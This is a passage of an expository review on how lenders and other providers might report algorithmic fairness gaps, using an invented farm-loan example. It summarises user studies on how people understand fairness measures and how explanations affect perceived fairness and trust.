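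When participants knew of no difference between the races, they preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. They rated it above the system that raised accuracy for Race B to 88% without lowering it for Race A, although the difference between those two ratings was mostly not statistically significant. The preference for keeping the difference was weaker when the race with worse results also had much less training data. Participants seem to have accepted a gap more readily when they thought one group's cases were harder to predict than when they suspected that the developers had collected too little data.

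The study is an imperfect guide to how farmers would react. Tong and colleagues recruited largely through a computer science department and data-science groups, and 52 of the 85 participants rated their knowledge of machine learning above the scale's midpoint. The researchers also varied accuracy instead of base rates because they thought lay people might misinterpret base rates.

Even so, a lender that publishes base rates should say how much of the approval gap they leave unexplained. If it reports only that 70% of large farms and 50% of smallholders are creditworthy, readers may wrongly conclude that this explains the whole difference in approvals. The difference in base rates accounts for 14 of the 24 points between the groups' overall approval rates, and for none of the 20-point gap among creditworthy farmers.

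### Putting the result into words

The lender has figures for 200 creditworthy smallholders and 420 creditworthy large farms. Another year's applicants would give slightly different rates even if the model stayed the same. For two approval rates p₁ and p₂, from groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the usual 95% margin of error on the gap is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ].

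With rates of 0.7 and 0.9, this gives 0.07, or seven percentage points. The gap is therefore likely to be between 13 and 27 points. A lender could tell farmers:

> We approved 70 of every 100 creditworthy smallholders who applied, and 90 of every 100 creditworthy large farms. We worked this out from 200 smallholders and 420 large farms. The real difference could be anywhere from 13 to 27 in every 100.

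A real lender would have to add that it can only estimate how many of the farmers it refused would have repaid. If it has no sound estimate, it can instead report that it approved 45 of every 100 smallholders and 69 of every 100 large farms among all applicants. Either way, readers have to trust the figures unless someone independent checks them, which a later section discusses.

The same result can look quite different in other forms.

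| Form | Result | What a reader could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 70 of 100 smallholders approved, 90 of 100 large farms | The groups were not the same size |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.78 | How many were approved: 7 and 9 of 100 give the same ratio |
| Ratio of wrongful refusal rates | 3 | Most creditworthy farmers in both groups were approved |
| Named measure | Equal opportunity gap of 20 percentage points | What the measure compares, and which group did worse |

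The two ratios describe the same decisions, but "three times as likely to be wrongly refused" sounds much worse than 0.78, which is just below the four-fifths threshold. Readers who have the counts can calculate both ratios.

Counts can mislead too. Two of five early testers of a fairness dashboard for recruitment found an example with equal numbers of women and men misleading, because it seemed to imply that the groups had to be the same size (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*). The phrase "of every 100" could give farmers the same idea, so the lender's statement also includes the real totals.

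None of the studies in this section directly compared counts with ratios or named measures. The main argument for counts is that people have had trouble with the alternatives.

### How well people understand the measures

Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) reported an early test in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*. They presented demographic parity to 147 people as a rule a manager had to follow, for example when making job offers. The participants then answered nine questions about it. One question was whether the rule would always let the manager make offers only to the best-qualified applicants (the correct answer was no).

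The average score was 6.2 out of 9. Seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so someone guessing would get about three or four of those right. Some of the errors came from people who replaced the rule with their own idea of fairness. Those who said they had applied only the rule averaged 7.1, compared with 4.9 for those who had used their own ideas. A lender that tests its statement should therefore ask what the figures show before asking whether they are fair.

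In a second study, Saha and colleagues gave each of 349 people one of four fairness rules, this time with pictures. People with more education understood the rules better. The hardest rule to understand required equal false negative rates, meaning that the same share of qualified candidates is turned down in each group. This rule is equal opportunity stated in terms of refusals. Its difficulty is a reason to give approvals first, although the researchers did not test a version about approvals. People who understood a rule poorly tended to object to it less, so a lender that gets no complaints about its fairness figures can't assume that farmers have understood and accepted them.

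Verheyden and colleagues tested understanding in more depth with FairAware, a dashboard that showed how often a program suggested job vacancies to different groups of candidates. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and built in disadvantages for groups including women and older people, so they knew which biases users should find. The dashboard displayed four measures for each group and combined them into an overall fairness score. Users could change how much each measure counted.

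The participants were 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. After a tutorial, they took a test of nine questions worth 12.5 points. They then used the dashboard for about 17 minutes and took the test again. The questions were of three kinds:

- Factual questions, worth 16% of the marks, asked for instance what an impact ratio of 0.75 means. (The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable results divided by the rate of the best-treated group.)
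- Prediction questions, worth 36%, asked for instance what would happen to the overall score if one measure got worse.
- Explanation questions, worth 48%, asked people to describe in their own words what a score meant or why the dashboard used several measures.

Participants' median score rose from 39.6% before they used the dashboard to 43.2% afterwards. The gain was statistically significant, but everyone answered the same questions twice and there was no comparison group, so practice may explain some of it. The human-resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

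How well people thought they understood was only weakly correlated with their scores (0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match). It was more strongly correlated with how familiar they already were with fairness measures (0.51). People who have seen such measures before may therefore think they understand them when they don't.

Despite low test scores, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the group that fared worst on an attribute they chose. Another 14 gave unclear answers, usually naming the attribute ("gender") instead of the group ("female"), and 14 were wrong. Test scores didn't predict who succeeded, but time spent on the task did. The dashboard showed each group's score in traffic-light colours, so people could find the lowest one without knowing what it measured. A lender can avoid the most common mistake by naming the group ("smallholders") in its statement instead of the attribute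 ("farm size").

Participants had particular trouble with the impact ratio. In the multiple-choice question, 57% picked the right meaning the first time and 61% the second. When they had to explain it in their own words, only about 40% got full marks. Of the 40 people who had chosen the right answer in the first test, 16 scored nothing for their explanation, although the correct option was still on the screen. Some of them may have written too little, since 11 of the 30 who had not chosen the right answer explained the ratio well. Even Verheyden and colleagues at one point describe a high impact ratio as a sign of unfairness, although by their own definition a low ratio is the warning sign.

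The overall score caused a different kind of confusion. During early testing, one person wondered whether 77% meant that 77 of every 100 people got fair treatment, but the score was a weighted mixture of four measures and didn't count people. Questions involving this score made up 72% of the marks, so the low results partly reflect how complicated the dashboard was. A farmer reading about a single difference in counts between groups has much less to learn. Farmers might score better on that simpler task, and a lender could find out by asking them a few questions such as "Which group was more likely to be wrongly refused?"

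### Warning people about bias as they decide

A loan officer could see figures for each group alongside every recommendation. Daish and colleagues tested a similar display in their parole experiment, where some recommendations came with a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. A dashed line marked the size and direction of the bias, and pointing at a feature's bar opened a note about the consequences. People who tried an early version struggled with these notes, so the researchers added a short introductory video.

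They report that gaps between groups shrank significantly in seven of ten comparisons of how participants treated people by race and sex. The number of decisions could explain much of this, as with the gaps in parole decisions described earlier. The table also shows the gaps in accuracy and the average gap that chance alone would produce for someone who treated both groups alike and was right 60% of the time.

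| | Alone (8 decisions) | With recommendation (16) | With recommendation and bias chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Accuracy gap expected by chance (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Parole denials that were correct | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 58.9% | 56.6% |
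| Usability score (0–100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. Denials of parole appear to have become much more accurate, but the figures are hard to reconcile. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who was right about 60% of them should have been right in more than half of their denials. The 45.3% accuracy for denials may be low because some participants denied parole to no one and the researchers counted their accuracy as zero. That would happen more often with 8 decisions than with 32.

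The clearest result is that people found the system significantly harder to use with the chart. They identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. Daish and colleagues call this a high degree of understanding, but even after watching the video, people were wrong about which group the bias hurt, if any, in four cases out of ten. A loan officer who makes that mistake might make the bias worse while trying to correct it.

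The bias was simulated. The researchers used random numbers to generate the charts, half showing high bias and half low, and exactly half of the AI's recommendations were right with both kinds of chart. A high-bias chart therefore gave participants no reason to think a particular recommendation was wrong, and the experiment tested only how people react to a warning about bias. The loan study by Goyal and colleagues is better evidence about disclosing real bias, because its model favoured men.

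### Describing the training data

A provider without results for each group may still know whose records it used to build the model. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) presented this kind of information as questions and answers. Users could look up how the developers had collected the data, which groups it covered, what it was meant for and what problems it had.

The researchers showed these explanations to 27 people for four imaginary systems. For bail decisions and recognising facial expressions, the data had obvious flaws, such as small samples and too few people from some groups. For university admissions and recognising speakers, the data was fairly balanced. Median trust was 26.5 for the systems with flawed data and 31 for those with balanced data, on a scale from 6 to 42. Fairness ratings were 17.5 and 22.5 respectively, on a scale from 4 to 28. People with no background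 in computing responded much as the machine-learning experts did.

These differences go in the right direction, but the explanations may not have caused all of them. Bail decisions always came with flawed data and admissions with balanced data, so people may have rated the bail decisions lower partly because they disliked the idea of a computer deciding on bail. Every participant also saw an explanation for every system, so the study can't show what they would have thought without one. Five of the 27 said they trusted the systems more just because someone had provided the information.

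Most participants (21 of 27) said the explanations helped them judge fairness, and 18 thought the figures on who was in the data were the most influential part. The other six said the explanations weren't enough, and three of them, all experts, wanted to know how the systems reached decisions. They were right to ask, because good coverage of a group in the data doesn't show that a model's results are fair. The lender's model could refuse too many smallholders even if its data included thousands of them, because the satellite misreads small fields or because loan size is a proxy for farm size. Poor coverage is still a good reason to investigate a model.

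### Small groups, missing records and readers in the worse-off group

Suppose a lender has only 20 creditworthy smallholders and approves 14 of them. The approval rate is still 70%, but the margin of error on the gap is now about 20 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to 40 points. The formula is only rough for a group this small. A warning beside the figure may not be enough. Two of Verheyden and colleagues' five early testers didn't immediately notice that a group was too small and started to interpret its results as usual. For such a group, the final dashboard showed only its name and size, with a note that there wasn't enough data.

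Hiding a small group's results prevents people from misreading them but could also hide real harm, and small groups are often the ones people most want to see. In *EARN Fairness*, 13 of the 18 participants preferred to compare combinations of attributes, such as young women with older men, although the model's test data covered only 200 borrowers. A lender can combine data from several years or neighbouring districts until the group is large enough, as long as it says it has done so. It should also protect applicants' privacy. If three women in a village applied and the lender published that one got a loan, neighbours might work out who was refused.

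Sometimes nobody has recorded the group at all. A lender can look up farm size in a land register, but it may have no record of an applicant's ethnicity, or even be forbidden to ask. It could guess group membership from a proxy, but wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true approval rates are 90% and 70%, and that 80% of the people the lender places in each group really belong there. If the errors have nothing to do with who gets approved, the lender will see

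0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86% and 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 = 74%.

The gap appears to be 12 points instead of 20. If the errors are linked to approval, the estimate could be too high or too low. A voluntary survey, kept separate from the loan decision, would be more reliable if enough applicants from each group answered. Until it has reliable figures, the lender should say that it doesn't know whether there is a gap, because readers may take silence to mean there isn't one.

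Readers who belong to the worse-off group have more at stake than most of the people in these studies. In the 2026 study, Luo and colleagues didn't tell participants whether the model would have approved them, because earlier research had found that people consider a system fairer when it favours them. This made the answers easier to compare, but they don't show how a smallholder who has just been refused a loan would read the lender's statement. Two of Anik and Bunt's experts looked at the data from a personal angle. One imagined being an Indian student who had been rejected by a university's system and then found that only 1% of its data came from Indians.

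A smallholder might make a similar connection and conclude that the lender refused her because her farm is small. The group figures can't show whether she is right. She might also read "70 of every 100" as her own chance of getting a loan, when it applies only to creditworthy smallholders and the rate for all smallholders is 45%. She probably wants to know how likely it is that her refusal was a mistake. In the invented example, 60 of the 220 smallholders refused would have repaid (27%), compared with 42 of the 186 large farms refused (23%). These figures are much closer together than the shares of creditworthy applicants who were refused (30% and 10%), because 50% of all the smallholders who applied would not have repaid, compared with 30% of the large farms. The lender therefore had proportionally more smallholders to refuse correctly, which lowers the share of their refusals that were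 wrongful.

A real lender can't calculate these shares, but it can report how many refusals it reversed after a review, separately for smallholders and large farms. It can also tell the applicant how to request a review.

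## Whether explanations raise trust in fairness or trust in the provider

If a smallholder gets a clear letter about why she was refused a loan and then tells a neighbour that the lender was fair, she could mean at least four things.

| Belief | What she might say | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| The lender treats groups equally | "They judge smallholders and large farms alike." | The gap between the groups is small on a stated measure |
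| The lender told her enough | "They explained why." | The account is correct, thorough and clear to her |
| The procedure was fair | "They used sensible facts, and I can appeal." | The data are relevant and accurate, the rules are consistent, and someone can correct mistakes |
| She can trust whoever decided | "I can rely on them." | The decision-maker is competent, well-meaning and honest |

Researchers who study justice in organisations use "informational fairness" for people's belief that they were told enough, and "procedural fairness" for their belief that the procedure was fair. They would count equal treatment of groups as part of distributive fairness, which concerns who gets what.

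Suppose a lender gives a smallholder a correct explanation of its decision on her loan and reviews its decisions on request. She has good reason to say that the lender informed her well and followed a fair procedure. But she would be wrong to conclude that its model treats creditworthy smallholders and creditworthy large farmers alike. Researchers who ask participants only how "fair" something was can't tell these beliefs apart.

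### One rating for several beliefs

In *Explaining Models*, 160 online workers in the United States read about criminal defendants from the COMPAS records and saw a model's prediction of whether each would reoffend. After each of six cases, they rated their agreement with one statement from 1 to 7: "How the software made the prediction was fair."

Half of the participants saw predictions from a model that was biased against black defendants. The others saw predictions from a model trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce the bias. The adjustment cut the model's weight for race from 0.177 to −0.036 and left its accuracy at about 67%. Each participant also saw one of four types of explanation:

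- the weight of each feature in the model
- the share of past defendants in each category, such as an age band or a race, who had the predicted outcome
- the changes to the defendant's details that would have reversed the prediction
- the share of similar past defendants who had the predicted outcome.

Participants rated the adjusted model as fairer than the biased one, and they gave lower ratings to predictions that would have been different if the defendant had been of the other race. However, about a third of participants thought using race was fair, or neither fair nor unfair, and this group did not rate the biased model lower than the adjusted one.

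Participants' comments show what else influenced their ratings. Some gave much the same rating every time because they trusted or distrusted such software in general. Others objected to a feature the model used, wanted facts it lacked, or suspected that the past data were biased. Several gave low ratings because they didn't have enough information to understand how the software used the data. One person found a rationale "so basic (no prior offenses) that it has to be fair".

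No explanation included the model's error rates for black and white defendants, so participants had no way to judge the gap that ProPublica had reported. Every participant saw some type of explanation, so the study can't show whether explaining a prediction changes how fair people rate it.

### Being told enough

In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) asked about several of these beliefs separately. In their pilot study, 58 people read about a man and a woman whose home loan applications an automated system had rejected. Everyone saw the applicants' details. One group saw nothing more, another also saw the features ranked by importance, and another saw the ranking plus three changes that would each have led to approval. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5.

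| | Details only | Ranking added | Ranking and changes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability of the explanation | 3.17 | 3.87 | 4.12 |
| Informational fairness | 2.79 | 3.33 | 3.92 |
| Procedural fairness | 3.28 | 3.40 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthiness of the decision-maker | 2.92 | 3.39 | 3.83 |

All four ratings rose with the amount of information, but they were not all closely correlated. This table shows the correlations between the two fairness ratings and the other two.

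| | Understandability | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Informational fairness | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Procedural fairness | 0.23 | 0.78 |

People who found the explanation easy to understand usually felt well informed, but they were hardly more likely to consider the procedure fair. Ratings of procedural fairness shared 61% of their variation (the squared correlation) with ratings of trustworthiness, but only 5% with ratings of understandability. The sample of 58 leaves a wide margin of error, but the likely ranges for the two correlations don't overlap. The true correlation with procedural fairness is probably between 0.65 and 0.86 for trustworthiness and between −0.03 and 0.46 for understandability.

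The correlation of 0.78 between the ratings for procedure and trustworthiness has several possible causes. People may trust a decision-maker because they approve of its procedure, or approve of the procedure because they already trust the decision-maker. A general attitude to computers could also raise both ratings. People who said they knew more about AI gave higher ratings for both, and some participants approved of the system simply because it was automatic. One wrote that with such a system "everybody is judged according to the same rules". Participants rated the automated system as the decision-maker, so the ratings don't measure what they thought of the company that used it.

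For the main study in *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) tested 397 people and added a group that learned only that the company had refused the loan. This time they asked about informational fairness and trustworthiness, and deliberately did not ask whether the decisions or the procedure were fair. They also asked what information, if any, was missing for judging whether the procedure was fair. The last column of the table counts people who said nothing was missing or left the answer blank.

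| What people saw | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness | Asked for nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 | 21% |
| Applicant's details added | 2.93 | 3.10 | 54% |
| Ranking of features added | 3.30 | 3.43 | 63% |
| Changes that would lead to approval added | 3.68 | 3.51 | 78% |

Between the first row and the last, informational fairness rose by almost a full point and trustworthiness by half a point. Schoeffer and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of the gain in trust came from feeling informed. The coefficient was 0.37 for the effect of the amount of information on informational fairness, and 0.78 for the effect of informational fairness on trustworthiness. More information therefore raised trust by making people feel better informed, with an indirect effect of 0.29 (the product of the two coefficients). The remaining direct effect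 of information on trust was −0.09, small but statistically significant, which means that among people who felt equally well informed, those who had seen more information trusted the system slightly less.

The researchers looked through the loan model's data and decisions for obvious problems but did not measure how fair it was, so we can't say whether the extra half-point of trust was deserved. The last column is more worrying, because nearly four in five people who saw the fullest explanation asked for nothing more to judge whether the procedure was fair. That explanation ranked gender as the least important feature and left out the approval rates for men and women. One person who did ask for more noticed that they couldn't tell how much gender had mattered.

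### A fair procedure

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested explanations alongside two changes to the procedure itself. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whose loan application a bank's algorithm had turned down. The researchers varied whether:

- the bank explained the weight of each piece of information and which changes would have led to approval
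- an employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence
- Kim could contest the decision, either by objecting and adding information or by asking a different person for a new decision
- the loan was for a house or a holiday.

Explanations strongly raised ratings of informational fairness, and a right to contest the decision raised ratings of procedural fairness. The method of contesting that the bank offered made no significant difference. Neither the employee's checks nor the purpose of the loan had a measurable effect on procedural fairness.

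Yurrita and colleagues also examined how these beliefs related to ratings of overall fairness. On a seven-point scale, each extra point of procedural fairness was associated with 0.87 more points of overall fairness, compared with only 0.27 for informational fairness. A study with a single question about fairness may therefore mostly measure what people think of the procedure. A bank could raise that rating by letting applicants appeal, even if its model remained just as unequal between groups.

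The procedural fairness score was the average of participants' answers to seven questions. The question about lack of bias came closest to equal treatment of groups, but participants had little basis for answering it. They saw only one refusal, and the researchers had withheld Kim's gender and removed gender from the list of information the bank used.

Explanations did seem to affect answers to another of the seven questions, which was about consistency. Participants who saw the weights thought the process more consistent, perhaps because they realised the bank applied the same criteria to every customer. That belief can be correct and still mislead people about fairness between groups. The farm-loan model, for example, applies the same criteria to every farmer but still disadvantages creditworthy smallholders.

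The right to contest also had limits. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's chance to express a view at −1.84 without that right and at −0.81 or −0.65 with it. Most participants thought Kim had little say even with that right.

### Asking directly about women and men

In *Fairness and Explanation in AI-Informed Decision Making*, Angerschmid, Zhou and colleagues (2022) asked 25 university students about fairness between groups. The students considered imaginary systems that set health-insurance prices or decided how soon a patient should get treatment. For each prediction, they rated on a four-point scale whether "female and male applicants are treated fairly by the system". They also answered six questions about trust in the system.

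Each student completed 18 tasks. In a third of them, the researchers added a note that the system treated similar men and women alike. In another third, the note described unequal treatment, such as men paying €30 more than women with a similar profile. The remaining tasks had no note. The researchers also varied whether students saw a list of how important each feature had been, a set of similar and contrasting cases, or no explanation.

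The note about unequal treatment lowered both fairness ratings and trust. The note about equal treatment raised fairness ratings slightly but did not significantly raise trust. People may already expect a system to treat men and women alike, so reading that it does may add little to their confidence.

When students had just read that the system treated men and women unequally, an explanation listing the important features raised both their trust and their belief that the system was fair to both groups, although the list could not change the unequal treatment. When they had read that the system treated both alike, explanations made no significant difference to fairness ratings. If explanations had helped the students judge fairness, they should have lowered ratings of the unfair system.

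The study was small, and its statistical tests treated the 450 answers as if they came from 450 different people, so the significance levels are unreliable. Students who saw every combination could also have guessed what the researchers were testing. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Angerschmid and colleagues' suggestion that designers can adjust explanations and fairness statements to maximise trust and perceived fairness, because a provider with a biased model could do this as easily as one with a fair model.

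### When better understanding lowers trust

The largest of these experiments, which used explanations of a loan model, had a different result. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested 818 people, about three quarters of whom had at most a beginner's knowledge of machine learning. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex to recommend approving or refusing loans. On test data, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

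Everyone saw the same seven scenarios. Three involved men, three involved women, and one compared a man and a woman who were identical except for sex but got different decisions. In the main comparison, 438 people each saw one of six types of chart. All six types showed the same feature contributions, so only the design differed.

Participants answered questions on three subjects:

- For comprehension, they said whether the model would approve the loan, which feature mattered most and which features pushed the decision each way.
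- For perceived bias, they said whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, left out features it should use, used unnecessary ones or was unfair.
- For trust, they rated the model's accuracy, its data, computer models in general, and how far they would trust the model to decide on loans for themselves and for others.

The table lists the charts from most to least perceived bias.

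| Chart | Design | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP force plot | One bar divided into contributions for and against | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| LIME | Bars in two directions, with the model's probabilities | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| ELI5 | Table of contributions in coloured rows | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | Bars leading step by step to the prediction | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
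| Anchors | If-then rule with examples | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | A graph for each feature of how changing it would change the prediction | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |

Trust rises and perceived bias falls with each chart down the table. People trusted the rules and the graphs most, although they understood these two least. Participants had to infer the size and direction of each contribution from them, but could read both directly from the other four charts.

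Individuals who understood more also tended to trust less (a correlation of −0.28). Kaufman and colleagues used a mediation analysis to ask whether perceived bias could account for this. Such an analysis divides the link between two measures into a part that runs through a third measure and a part that doesn't. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. The part that runs through perceived bias is therefore

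0.27 × (−2.35) = −0.63.

Someone who scored ten points higher on comprehension would, on average, trust the model about six points less because of the bias they saw. The remaining effect of comprehension on trust was +0.05, which was not significantly different from zero.

These figures come from answers to the same survey, so they can't show what caused what. Someone who distrusts a model might study it more closely and notice more bias. The researchers therefore ran three further experiments, each comparing two versions of what people saw. Effects are in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

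| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figures added to the ceteris-paribus graphs | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Biased model replaced by a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Same biased model, with a more complicated chart instead of a simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the experiment with exact figures, people saw the same biased model in more detail, understood it better and trusted it less. In the fairness experiment, the researchers constrained a new model so that its approval rates were nearly equal between men and women and between older and younger people. People trusted this model more, as they should if they can see the improvement.

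In the remaining experiment, people trusted the same biased model more when its chart showed extra graphs as they pointed at each feature. This increase in trust was almost half as large as the increase from making the model fairer, and comprehension barely changed. The simpler chart also lacked axes, so we can't tell which difference caused the effect. A lender might add such graphs with good intentions, and a comprehension test would be unlikely to reveal that they had made the bias less noticeable.

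These results depend on a bias that people could see. Sex was one of five features in the charts, and the scenario with the matched man and woman showed discrimination almost directly. A refused farmer has no such comparison, and her explanation may list only a proxy for sex. In the Goyal study, charts did not alert people to bias through a proxy. Listing sex could also lead people to see too much bias, since some participants thought even the fairer model was discriminatory because its features included sex and age.

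Participants trusted the model more when they believed it would give them a loan, or that it would be right to refuse them. Together, the two beliefs were associated with trust 1.26 standard deviations higher, nearly three times the effect of making the model fairer. This is a correlation, and people who trust a model may be more willing to accept a refusal from it. But it suggests that a survey of approved borrowers would overstate how much applicants trust the lender's model.

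It is also hard to say how much trust the biased model deserved. It was slightly more accurate than the fairer model (81.4% compared with 79.0%), so its accuracy deserved a little more trust, but its fairness deserved much less. The trust score combined questions about accuracy with questions about relying on the model, and no single score could be appropriate for both. None of the questions were about the lender.

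### What people do to a bank that may treat groups differently

Some evidence on providers comes from the Behavioural Insights Team's *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information*, which reports a 2019 experiment with real money. In it, 1,828 people in the UK acted as spectators in a game about two banks. Other participants had already played bank executives and chosen a strategy. Those who chose Bank A, which used ordinary financial information, earned £5. Those who chose Bank B, which used advanced computing and a wider range of personal information, earned £6.50.

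Each spectator saw one player who had chosen Bank A and one who had chosen Bank B, and could move money between them but had nothing to gain from doing so. Moving 75p from the Bank B player would leave both with £5.75. Moving more would leave the Bank B player with less than the Bank A player, which looks like punishment.

The control group read a neutral description of Bank B. The other spectators also read that the bank used information linked to gender, to ethnicity or to social media use, and might therefore offer different amounts of credit to different groups.

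| Difference in credit that Bank B might cause | Average amount moved to the Bank A player | Moved more than 75p |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 28p | 17.5% |
| Between men and women | 62p | 31.8% |
| Between ethnic groups | 63p | 33.5% |
| Between people with a larger and smaller social media presence | 76p | 33.8% |

Nearly twice as many spectators punished the Bank B player when they read about a possible gap between groups. For comparison, the researchers asked all spectators to imagine that Bank B avoided British corporation tax. Spectators in the control group would have moved 155p for tax avoidance, 127p more than they had moved for the neutral description. Mentioning a possible gap between groups added between 35p and 45p, so spectators punished it about a third as severely as tax avoidance.

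Spectators penalised a bank just as heavily when it might favour people with a large social media presence, though social media use isn't a protected attribute. They may have been punishing intrusive use of data as much as unequal treatment. When the researchers asked them to assume that Bank B made more accurate predictions, the amounts they would have moved in the three gap conditions fell to between 44p and 49p. The Behavioural Insights Team warns that banks could exploit this by overstating their accuracy, and that they might avoid being open about their methods for fear of losing business.

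This experiment is cleaner than the others in one respect, because the researchers described Bank B themselves and the bank got no credit for being honest about the problem. How spectators treated the Bank B player therefore reflects what they thought of the strategy itself. A lender that publishes its own 20-point gap might face less anger because people may respect the admission, but the experiment didn't test this. It also didn't include an explanation of any decision.

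### Why farmers may distrust a firm whose model they understand

Some of farmers' reasons for distrusting an AI provider have little to do with how its model works. In *Artificial intelligence in farming*, Gardezi, Joshi and colleagues (2023) discuss farmers' trust in the companies that supply AI for precision agriculture, which uses sensors and field data to advise on tasks such as sowing and spraying. They recommend explainable models but also consider three other sources of distrust.

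Suppose a system recommends when to spray a crop with fungicide, and residue remains on the produce at harvest. It may be unclear who is responsible, because the farmer may have followed the advice or sprayed too late, and several companies may have supplied parts of the system. A farmer who uses a crop consultant can ask questions before acting and knows whom to blame afterwards. An explanation of the recommended date doesn't let the farmer ask questions or show who is to blame.

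Another source of distrust is the company's control over data. Modern machinery collects information about yields and soil, often under licence terms that farmers can't negotiate. A farmer who changes supplier may lose past records. Some companies sell seeds or equipment as well as digital advice, so they could use farm data to decide what to sell. Farmers also worry that insurers could use the data against them. A chart might correctly explain a fertiliser recommendation and still leave a farmer wondering whether the firm profits from the fertiliser. These concerns fit the German survey described earlier, in which half of the dairy farmers wanted full information about how their data is used.

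The remaining source concerns fairness between groups. Companies develop most tools for a few commodity crops on medium-sized and large farms, because that is where the market is, so the advice may suit small or mixed farms badly. A smallholder could think the company competent and honest but still doubt that its forecasts work as well for her as for a large grower. Another farmer might accept that the forecasts work equally well for everyone but distrust the company over its data. Gardezi and colleagues base their argument on earlier research and ran no experiment to test which of their recommendations would raise trust or by how much.

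Farmers seem to trust advisers far more than AI. *Farmers Adopt AI While Still Trusting Agronomists Most* (St. James, 2026) reports that 56% of surveyed farmers named technical agronomists as a trusted source for decisions, while 6% named AI. One reason could be that farmers can ask agronomists questions, but agronomists also have local knowledge and often a long relationship with the farm. These percentages concern farming advice, so they don't show whether farmers would believe an agronomist who vouched for a lender's loan model. In the study of Kim's loan, 47 of the 267 participants wanted applicants to be able to discuss a decision with a person, even though adding an employee's checks had not improved ratings of the procedure.

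### Information, goodwill or both

The experiments above measured different beliefs. "Mixed" in the table means that the questions combined a belief with others.

| Experiment | Equal treatment of groups | Being told enough | Fair procedure | Trust in the model | Trust in the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explaining Models* | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | No | No |
| Schoeffer and colleagues, pilot | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
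| Schoeffer and colleagues, main study | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yurrita and colleagues | Mixed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Angerschmid and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Mixed | No | Mixed | Yes | No |
| Behavioural Insights Team | No | No | No | No | Indirectly, through money |

No row has a "yes" for both equal treatment and trust in the provider, so the studies can't show directly which kind of trust an explanation raises. None of the experiments specifically recruited farmers. But the studies give some indication of why ratings change.

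One possibility is that explanations inform people about fairness. In that case, they should raise ratings of a fair model and lower ratings of an unfair one. Another is that people take an explanation as a sign of goodwill, and then ratings should rise whether or not the model is fair. If both happen, the effects add up for a fair model and work against each other for an unfair one. Write g for the change due to goodwill and i for the change due to information. If both are the same size for either model, then

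change for a fair model = g + i

change for an unfair model = g − i.

Suppose an explanation raises the average rating by 0.6 for a fair model and by 0.2 for an unfair one. Then g is 0.4, the average of the two changes, and i is 0.2, half the difference between them. A lender that tests only its own model measures only one of the changes, so it can't tell whether a rise of 0.6 came from people learning that the model is fair or from their gratitude for the letter.

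People can learn about fairness from explanations when the bias is visible in them. In *Explaining Models*, participants gave lower ratings to the model that was biased by race, and in the experiments by Kaufman and colleagues, exact figures reduced trust in a model that was biased by sex. Any goodwill people felt for being given the extra figures did not outweigh what they learned from them.

Other results look more like goodwill toward the provider. The students who had just read about unequal treatment gave the system higher ratings when they also saw a list of important features. In the main study by Schoeffer and colleagues, people trusted the system more because they felt better informed, although they had learned nothing about results for different groups. In Anik and Bunt's study, some people trusted the systems more just because they had been told about the training data.

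Goodwill is only one possible cause of these gains. People may take a longer explanation as a sign of competence, or may feel less frustrated after getting an answer. Researchers would need to ask people what they think of the provider's motives before attributing the gains to goodwill, and they did not do so in any of these experiments. In the Goyal study, charts that hid the bias behind a proxy did not significantly raise fairness ratings, so simply providing an explanation doesn't always win approval.

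Explanations probably raise both trust in fairness and trust in the provider, and the balance depends on what people can see in them. A chart that includes sex or race gives people information they can use to judge fairness, and their fairness ratings can fall. The smallholder's letter doesn't give her that information. If she rates the lender as fairer after reading it, she is probably responding to being told enough, to the chance of an appeal or to her opinion of the lender. Her rating is evidence that she has judged the lender's treatment of smallholders only if the lender has also shown her the results for each group and asked about them separately from its own reputation.

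## How explanations create trust that is not deserved

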